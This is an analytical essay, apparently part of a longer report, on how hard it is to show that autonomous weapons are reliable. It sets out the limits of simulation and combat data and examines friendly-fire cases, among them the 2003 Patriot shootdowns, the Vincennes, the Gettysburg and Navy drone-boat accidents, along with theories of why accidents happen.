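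Simulation is the other obvious way to get more trials. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible. The doubts are then about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the *test oracle*, the program or person that decides if each result was correct, is accurate. If the oracle misses half the errors, testers need 5,990 apparently clean trials instead of 2,995. If the simulator leaves out wet roads, even a million trials won't test performance on them.

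Simulated trials count as evidence to the extent that testers have compared them with real ones. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes one way to begin this comparison. Researchers flew a swarm outdoors near Bordeaux, sometimes with an extra drone acting as an intruder, then simulated every scenario with the same control software and a flight model fitted to the real flight paths. This is a sound basis for simulating similar flights. But all the real flights took place on two days in April, in winds of 18 to 22 kilometres an hour with stronger gusts, so they give less reason to trust the model in snow or a gale.

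*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a more formal method, SureSim. Testers run a few trials both in reality and in simulation, measure how far the two sets of results differ, and use the difference to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. In evaluations of robot-control software, this saved more than 20 to 25 per cent of the hardware trials.

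That saving is useful, but much smaller than people often hope to get from simulation. If it applied to the drones, it would cut the 2,995 real trials to roughly 2,250 to 2,400. Even that may be optimistic, because SureSim estimates average performance. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a few hundred paired trials would probably contain no real errors, so testers would learn little about whether the simulator predicts errors correctly.

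The Nebraska swarm shows what a simulation can leave out. Phillips and colleagues started from a published method for avoiding collisions, but their first version ran too slowly on the drones' small computers. A central controller was also too unreliable over the radios. They had to change the design before it worked outdoors. Simulation is probably most useful for conditions that engineers already know about, such as a bus beside every tank or a radio that loses one message in ten. It can also help them choose which real trials to fly. It is much weaker evidence about conditions nobody has thought of.

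### Learning from combat

War provides conditions that a test range lacks, including a real enemy. A large fleet could also carry out thousands of engagements in a few weeks, far more than most test programmes could stage.

A similar argument about driverless cars took place on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025. The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year estimate silly because it assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that deciding whether to allow cars on the roads in large numbers differs from checking their record after they have been there for years. Jones was right that a large fleet gathers data quickly, but those data come too late to inform the decision to allow the fleet on the roads.

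Strigini also conceded that the calculation assumes nothing changes in the cars or in how people use them, which is normally wrong. The calculation is still useful as a best case, since changes can only make a claim harder to support. Even in that best case, a drone release replaced after a fortnight would need about 214 engagements a day, all correct and with known outcomes, to reach 2,995.

Outcomes are the hardest part to establish, because the attacking side may have no one near the target to see what a one-way drone hit. If investigators discover only one unintended engagement in ten, they need about 30,000 engagements with no reported error to support a claim that the rate of unintended engagements is below 1 in 1,000. The undiscovered errors are also unlikely to be a random sample, because units have more reason to publish video of a destroyed tank than to check whether they hit a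 bus. Combat data would be much stronger evidence if each drone transmitted its last pictures and its software version before impact, and if people outside the unit checked a random sample of strikes. These reviewers would also need to know how many drones flew, including those that vanished.

Even with perfect records, people near the targets would bear the risk of testing the fleet in combat. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the fleet would make about three unintended engagements while gathering 2,995 results. If the whole fleet has the fault that appears on wet roads, the first combat evidence of it could be 250 unintended engagements in a single mission. Giving each update to a few units first would reduce that number.

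## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Combat errors involving automated weapons are seldom well documented, but three from the 2003 invasion of Iraq were. All three involved the Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber on 23 March, and a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The shootdowns killed three aircrew. British investigators had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides, far more evidence than investigators would usually have after a one-way drone hit the wrong vehicle.

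### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van from which two operators run engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the battery's computer follows it as a *track* and classifies it, mainly by its flight path, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. One class is *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery.

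The computer also uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF), an electronic query to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1. A correct reply marks the aircraft as friendly. The lack of a reply is harder to interpret, because the aircraft may be an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or a friendly aircraft that the battery lacks the codes to query.

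In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, a Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounted that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it advised leaving the automatic mode off. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched the mode on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. After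 that war, the Army had great confidence in the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 in the morning. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 IFF transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation during the mission (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The air force had procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

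The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The descending bomber met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types that exist worldwide. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could send an IFF interrogation only in Mode 4, and it got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. The missile struck the Tornado at about 17,900 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

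The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British account. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first appearance of the track and the point at which the computer recommended firing, but neither source explains the difference.

A minute was long enough for the crew to check with battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture of the air traffic. But the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The lack of this equipment may also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes.

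The crew could also have waited. The board concluded that the computer would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and had spent little time on false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it would have been heading for their own radar.

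The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's isolation and the transponder fault. Planners had also set the return route without considering where the Patriots were or which way their missiles would fly. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

US Central Command's investigation gave more weight to the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is consistent with the British findings, but the British board also treated the rules as part of the cause, because a crew that obeyed them could still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

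### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy battery and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes a pilot complaining that Patriots were locking on to friendly aircraft "on a regular basis".

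Commanders had ordered some Patriot batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, by Hawley's account, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the director either didn't know this or had forgotten it. The first launcher to become ready fired at once.

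The missile flew towards the false track and switched on its seeker, which detected a real F/A-18 nearby. It shot down the jet, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft.

Central Command's summary describes the events differently, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, operators at one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how so many people could mistake a fighter for a much faster missile.

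The two versions conflict on whether anybody deliberately ordered the shot, but they may agree more about the false track than they seem to. *Machine Failing* cites a 2004 analysis by Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which suggests that nearby Patriot radars following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If so, both batteries may have seen the same false missile track, created by the same fighter and their own radars, and the second report would have done very little to confirm the first. Postol called the analysis "an informed guess", and the public record doesn't settle whether it is right.

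An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had taught them. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. The standby order had been a sensible precaution, but it depended on everyone remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire.

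### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

The share of Patriot engagements that went wrong depends on what one counts:

| What the source counts | Friendly-fire cases | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units (Hawley) | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| The same, with the F-16 incident and one more engagement in the total (*Machine Failing*) | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Shootdowns per coalition aircraft sortie (calculated from Defense Science Board figures) | 2 | 41,000 | 0.005% |

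Hawley's count is the better measure of the Patriot's decisions to fire, because the Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident. The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, and the task force called the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success".

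By the measures that testers use for a drone's recogniser, the Patriots had a recall of 100 per cent, since they engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they were defending. Their precision was only 82 per cent, even though they rarely fired on friendly aircraft, because coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile the Patriots engaged (last row of the table). The task force estimated that, with about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could happen once or twice.

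Such a rare failure would have been hard to measure in ordinary trials. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties without an error. However, testers had found the underlying problem with far fewer sorties.

### What earlier tests had found

Hawley reported in 2007 that a series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' training and procedures never covered it. Many users still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. *Machine Failing* cites a more specific finding by the analyst Paul Scharre, that operational tests had revealed the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed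 the Tornado's crew. Nobody had corrected this problem or included it in operator training.

The F/A-18 shootdown was less clearly foreseeable. Tests had revealed classification errors in general, but *Machine Failing* treats the false tracks produced by neighbouring radars as relatively hard to predict.

The Defense Science Board task force found a similar history with IFF. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second main shortfall it identified was that Patriots, radar aircraft and naval air-defence ships shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended repairing IFF,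 adding protections such as safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control over the battery's main actions. Its full report is classified.

In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the version the Army published, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), already discusses the war in Iraq. But the Army had known that the subject needed attention, since it had published Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) nine years before the invasion.

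### Supervision in name only

In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the investigators' documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

They traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. As the Army added software over 25 years, the operators went from running engagements to supervising a computer that ran them. Supervising is in some ways harder. A supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but must know the computer well enough to catch its rare errors quickly.

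The Army's training didn't change to match. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating fixed drills. Routine postings also put inexperienced people in key positions and moved them on before they became experts. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley wrote that officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Laboratory experiments have also found that people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

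The Tornado case also fails the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires a responsible person who understands the weapon. Testers knew that the computer could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army hadn't told the operators in the van.

Hawley has a professional interest in this explanation, as a specialist in human performance whose warnings the Army had ignored. But Hawley also criticised other specialists, whose assessments of the Patriot over 20 years had concentrated on features such as controls and displays and missed the larger problem. The British board independently reached much the same conclusions about training and trust.

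The sources disagree more about the remedy. The task force wanted operators to have more control. Hawley supported that but doubted it would be enough, because people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening in seconds. Hawley would also keep the automatic mode for mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

*Machine Failing* blames the way the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software, consulting users mainly at the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. On this view, even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to prevent the shootdowns. That seems too pessimistic about the Tornado. A short delay would probably have saved it, and better training on false alarms would have given the Patriot crew a reason to wait. Late feedback also can't be the whole explanation,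 because testers had reported the misclassification before the war and the Army went ahead without fully fixing it.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the rule largely ended the Patriot's role in the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

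The commander of the British air force recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. These measures address the fault that the Tornado's crew could not see. The Ministry of Defence was carrying them out by May 2004.

The US Army replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It prevents the battery from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents, so readying the launchers no longer amounts to permission to fire. The Army also began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications.

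In 2006 the Army tested a large software upgrade and a new command centre, which was meant to give battalions a better picture of the air traffic. According to Hawley, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The crews had not reached the required standard beforehand, so it was hard to tell how far the software was to blame. Testers rescripted some events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The problems with training and human performance were nonetheless mostly ignored in the request to release the upgrade.

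The Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, concluded from a later test that operating the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By then, Hawley's team had demonstrated a better teaching method, in which trainees repeatedly practiced difficult cases with expert instructors. Units could buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method. In 2017 Hawley wrote that tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

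The Army made it harder for a battery to fire by itself, but there is much less evidence that crews became good at spotting the computer's mistakes. The later combat record is hard to use as evidence because the Air Force's restrictions required crews to ask permission before firing, so the decision didn't rest on their own judgment.

### The comparison with drones

Drone makers have much the same reason as the Patriot's programmers to set broad criteria. A recogniser that accepts every kind of tank can serve many customers and will miss few targets, but it will also accept more things that aren't tanks. The British board's remedy, fitting the criteria to the enemy present, would suit drones well. A vendor that updates its software every fortnight could apply it sooner than the Patriot's developers.

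A drone searching a town would encounter so many civilian vehicles that even a low error rate could lead to many mistaken attacks, as with the 41,000 sorties. IFF would help less than it does in the air. An army could put transponders on its own tanks, but a civilian bus wouldn't have one, so the drone couldn't use the lack of a signal to tell the bus from an enemy vehicle.

An order like the one to bring the launchers to ready could also cause an unintended attack by a drone fleet. An officer might tell 300 drones to arm, intending to approve the targets later, without knowing that an update or an earlier order had left 50 of them free to attack by themselves. A consent step like Weapon Safe would prevent this while the radio link worked. A drone that had lost its link would be even more isolated than the battery that shot down the Tornado, because that battery could communicate with its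 neighbour.

The comparison with drone fleets is weaker on time pressure. The Patriot crew had to decide quickly because they believed a missile was about to hit them. An operator sending drones against tanks can usually wait, send a second drone to look, or call off the attack. If operators have only seconds to approve each target, that is often because commanders or designers have chosen a fast pace of attack.

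Operator-supervised interceptors that protect other drones are a closer match to the Patriot. The Pentagon's directive exempts them from senior review, and a similar exemption would probably cover the Patriot's defence of bases. The shootdowns are a good reason to be wary of these exemptions. The Patriots were defending troops and their operators could intervene, yet they shot down friendly aircraft misidentified as missiles, killing three people.

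The Patriot should also have been easier to supervise than a drone fleet. Two operators and a headquarters watched each battery's tracks, and US units fired on only 11 targets in about a month. The Patriot's failures are therefore a discouraging precedent, but they don't prove that drone operators would do worse, because a drone that is slow to attack doesn't put its operator's life at risk.

After the shootdowns, the Air Force was able to take over the decision to fire because the Army had no more than about 40 Patriot batteries in the war. A headquarters could not approve every attack by thousands of drones in the same way, so it would have to rely on limits set beforehand or ground the drones until engineers found the fault.

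Finding the fault might take too long. The British summary appeared 14 months after the Tornado's loss, and Central Command took 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. A drone updated every two weeks would go through about 43 software versions in 20 months.

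## Other accidents with automated weapons and what explains them

In incidents 36 years apart, two US Navy cruisers fired on the wrong aircraft, much as the Patriot crews did. Both ships carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis has a mode in which it can fire by itself, but on both ships the captain decided to shoot.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

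On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily and answering the ship's IFF query with a civilian code. But sailors in the ship's control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed.

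The US military's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that a sailor had probably left the IFF equipment trained on the airport and picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. Once the crew expected an F-14, they seem to have interpreted later readings to match. Fogarty suggested that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" played a major part, and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed.

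That conclusion understates the design's faults. The large screens showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude, so to tell whether one was climbing, a sailor had to compare successive readings on a small display. Some later analysts also blame a change of track number. The airliner's first number was reassigned to a distant US Navy jet that was descending, so a sailor who looked up the old number would have got accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This would explain the false reports, but nobody has proved it.

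The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide, and a recent attack gave him reason not to wait. In May 1987 the frigate *Stark* had held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and two missiles from the jet killed 37 sailors. But the captain of another frigate, the *Sides*, which had older equipment and wasn't in a gunfight, followed the same airliner as Rogers and judged that it was no threat.

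### The Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was directing air defence in the Red Sea for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. American jets had just attacked the Houthis in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

The *Gettysburg*'s crew should have been able to identify American aircraft through IFF and through Link 16, a data network over which friendly aircraft report their position and identity. Both systems had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and that evening Link 16 had been down for about three hours. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could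 land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.

The crew of the *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled two returning F/A-18s "unknown", then took them for anti-ship missiles, and the ship fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer watching the battle for the strike group's admiral gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

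A year later, the Navy published a heavily redacted 152-page report that held the captain mainly responsible and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Investigators also criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for not speaking up and relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training and a lack of cohesion but doesn't mention the faulty equipment.

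That omission matters because the Navy later found the IFF software problem went well beyond cruisers. The War Zone reported that by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, blamed software much more in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which he wrote before the findings came out. According to Eyer, Aegis blocks a shot at any aircraft that gives a valid encrypted IFF reply, but faulty software was delaying some of those replies, along with Link 16 messages and reports from the ship's electronic sensors. He also wrote that the Navy's engineers had delivered the program with these faults and had not told the crew. The Navy has confirmed the IFF software problem but not the rest of this account.

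Eyer thought the faults had made the shootdown inevitable. The investigators disagreed. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. They may be right about the strike group as a whole, since the jets were approaching their own carrier. The sailors on watch are harder to blame, because they trusted an IFF system and nobody had told them it was broken.

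General advice about how much to trust the computer is of little use to a drone operator, because more trust might have saved the airliner in 1988 and less might have saved the F/A-18. The operator needs to know which functions are working at that moment. Even the status displays that the Pentagon's directive requires might not reveal a fault like the one Eyer describes, because a delayed IFF reply looks the same as no reply.

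### Losses in the war with Iran

Much less is known about the aircraft the United States has lost to friendly fire in 2026. On the night of 1 March, US time, three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. The next day, US Central Command reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said the cause was under investigation, and it does not appear to have published any findings since.

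The statement left open whether the weapons were fired from the ground or the air. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites press reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that nobody has explained why the pilot did not recognise the F-15Es. If the press reports are right, a human pilot fired at all three jets, and there is so far no official evidence that AI was involved. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* nevertheless treats the case as a warning about AI.

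A US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. Two days later the Pentagon announced that it would use that phrase in place of "friendly fire" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The change could make such cases harder to count, because "incorrect targeting" seems to also cover mistaken attacks on civilian targets, such as a bus.

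### Drone boats in Navy trials

Newer systems have also had accidents. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported that August. Video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

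A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but declined medical attention.

The Navy declined to comment on either accident. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, though it has not publicly linked the pause to the accidents.

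The evidence for these causes is thin because it comes from one anonymous source. But the new drone programmes commonly pair one company's vehicle with another's software. Testers who checked each product separately could still have missed a fault in the messages between the two products.

| Accident | Harm | Type | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 civilians killed | Attack on civilians | Present and holding correct data, but poor displays probably contributed |
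| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | One jet destroyed, nobody killed | Fratricide | A cause, together with human error |
| Drone boats, 2025 | One person thrown overboard | Test accidents | A cause, according to one anonymous source |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Three jets destroyed, nobody killed | Fratricide | Unknown |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | One jet lost, nobody killed | Fratricide | Unknown |

### Accidents that nobody could plan for

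The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are *complex*, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody anticipated, and *tightly coupled*, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

The *Gettysburg* shootdown looks like a good example of complexity. A landing helicopter, an interrupted data link, a change in the jets' missions and a software fault were largely unrelated, but together they hid two friendly aircraft. The towed boat that accelerated may be another example, if the cause was a miscommunication between its onboard system and the outside software.

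Perrow's idea of tight coupling explains the *Vincennes* accident better than the *Gettysburg* one. Rogers had only minutes to decide, but the *Gettysburg*'s IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, so somebody could have warned each new watch. Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove, since almost any warship looks complex after an accident. It doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, either.

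Perrow's theory is more useful as advice on design. He warned that safety devices can themselves make a system more complex. With identification friend or foe (IFF), for example, crews came to treat a missing reply as a sign of danger, so a fault in the safety device made a shot more likely. Designers can also loosen the coupling between steps. If a drone had to wait 30 seconds between choosing a tank and attacking it, people and other sensors would have a chance to detect a mistake and stop the attack. An interceptor can't wait that long, so it would need another safeguard against mistakes, such as the safe corridors recommended after the Patriot shootdowns.

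### Training and culture

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took a more hopeful view than Perrow. In the 1980s they studied organisations that had few accidents despite running dangerous, complicated operations, among them US aircraft carriers. They found that people on the flight deck trained constantly and watched one another's work, and that even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe.

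The Navy's account of the *Gettysburg* suggests that many of these habits were missing. Investigators found too little "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up against a senior's mistake. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One official complained that their joint exercise had lasted only two days, which left no time to fix what went wrong and try again.

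The *Sides* also offers some support, because its captain judged the Iranian airliner correctly with less advanced equipment. But the two ships were in such different situations that it's hard to say how much credit its crew deserves.

The *Truman*'s deployment also shows how easily an organisation can lose such habits. Besides the jet that the *Gettysburg* shot down, the carrier lost two more F/A-18s in accidents and collided with a merchant ship, all within five months. At the end of 2025 the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea, according to Breaking Defense. Carriers earned their reputation by repeating similar operations thousands of times with enough people to watch them. A drone unit that received frequent updates would have much less chance to repeat the same operation.

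### When practice drifts from the rules

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, offered another explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of the April 1994 accident in which two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* recounts that the pilots queried the helicopters by IFF (identification friend or foe) without success and looked at them from close range, but mistook them for Iraqi Mi-24s.

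Snook found that the written rules should have prevented this, but over about three years each unit had adapted them to its own work. Helicopters routinely entered the zone before the fighters had swept it, and they used an IFF code and a radio frequency meant for outside the zone. Controllers in a radar aircraft knew the helicopters were there, but no one took charge of warning the fighters. Snook called this gradual departure from the rules *practical drift*. Each shortcut made sense to the people who used it and did no harm until the units had to rely on one another.

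Drift explains part of the *Gettysburg* case. Crews had grown used to equipment that kept failing, and they did not properly report the failures up the chain of command. The investigators also complained of "informality" between commanders. Drift explains the *Vincennes* less well, because its crew seems to have misread a fast-moving situation. It hardly applies to the drone boats, which were too new for anyone to have formed bad habits.

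Software updates could create a similar gap without any drift. Suppose a unit's instructions say that a drone circles when it loses its link, and an update makes it keep searching instead. From the moment the update is installed, the unit could follow its instructions exactly and still be wrong about what the drone will do. An accurate release note would help if the vendor disclosed the known faults and the note reached operators before their next flight.

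### Repeating the same mistake

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre argued that the worst accidents with autonomous weapons could be much larger than those with weapons that need a person for each attack. A person who makes a mistake may notice and stop, and someone else in the same position might have judged the situation differently. A faulty autonomous weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets until a person stops it or it runs out of ammunition, and every copy of it may do the same.

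The harm then depends roughly on how fast the weapon attacks and how long people take to stop it. In the *Gettysburg* incident, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. A drone fleet that made one wrong attack every ten seconds would make almost 30 in that time. Each one-way drone can hit only one target, but this does little to limit the damage if hundreds are in the air.

No autonomous weapon is known to have made a series of attacks in any of this section's cases, so the cases don't test Scharre's argument directly. They do show that people can repeat mistakes too. The *Gettysburg* fired at a second friendly jet while the first was going down, and one Kuwaiti pilot may have fired at three.

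People who can see or hear one another may copy an error almost as reliably as software does. On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied ships and troops fired on their own transport aircraft carrying paratroopers to Sicily. Once some gunners had opened fire, others joined in, and they shot down 23 of the 144 aircraft.

Scharre is still right that software makes this worse. The gunners in Sicily had to be within sight of the transports to join in the firing, whereas drones with the same faulty recogniser could all make the same mistake hundreds of kilometres apart, without any contact.

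### Mistakes before automation

Troops killed their own side by mistake long before computers helped them choose targets, as they did in Sicily. New Lines reports that, by some estimates, friendly fire accounts for up to 20 per cent of wartime casualties. In the 1991 Gulf War it killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. Most of the 35 died when tank crews and pilots misidentified vehicles they had picked out themselves. A defender of automation could fairly say that drones with good sensors might do better than tired people looking through dust and darkness.

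However, these percentages are a poor measure of how often people make mistakes. The 1991 share was high partly because Iraq killed so few Americans. If it had killed 1,000 instead of 113, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been about 3 per cent of the total. Fratricide figures also leave out civilians, such as the 290 people killed on Iran Air 655.

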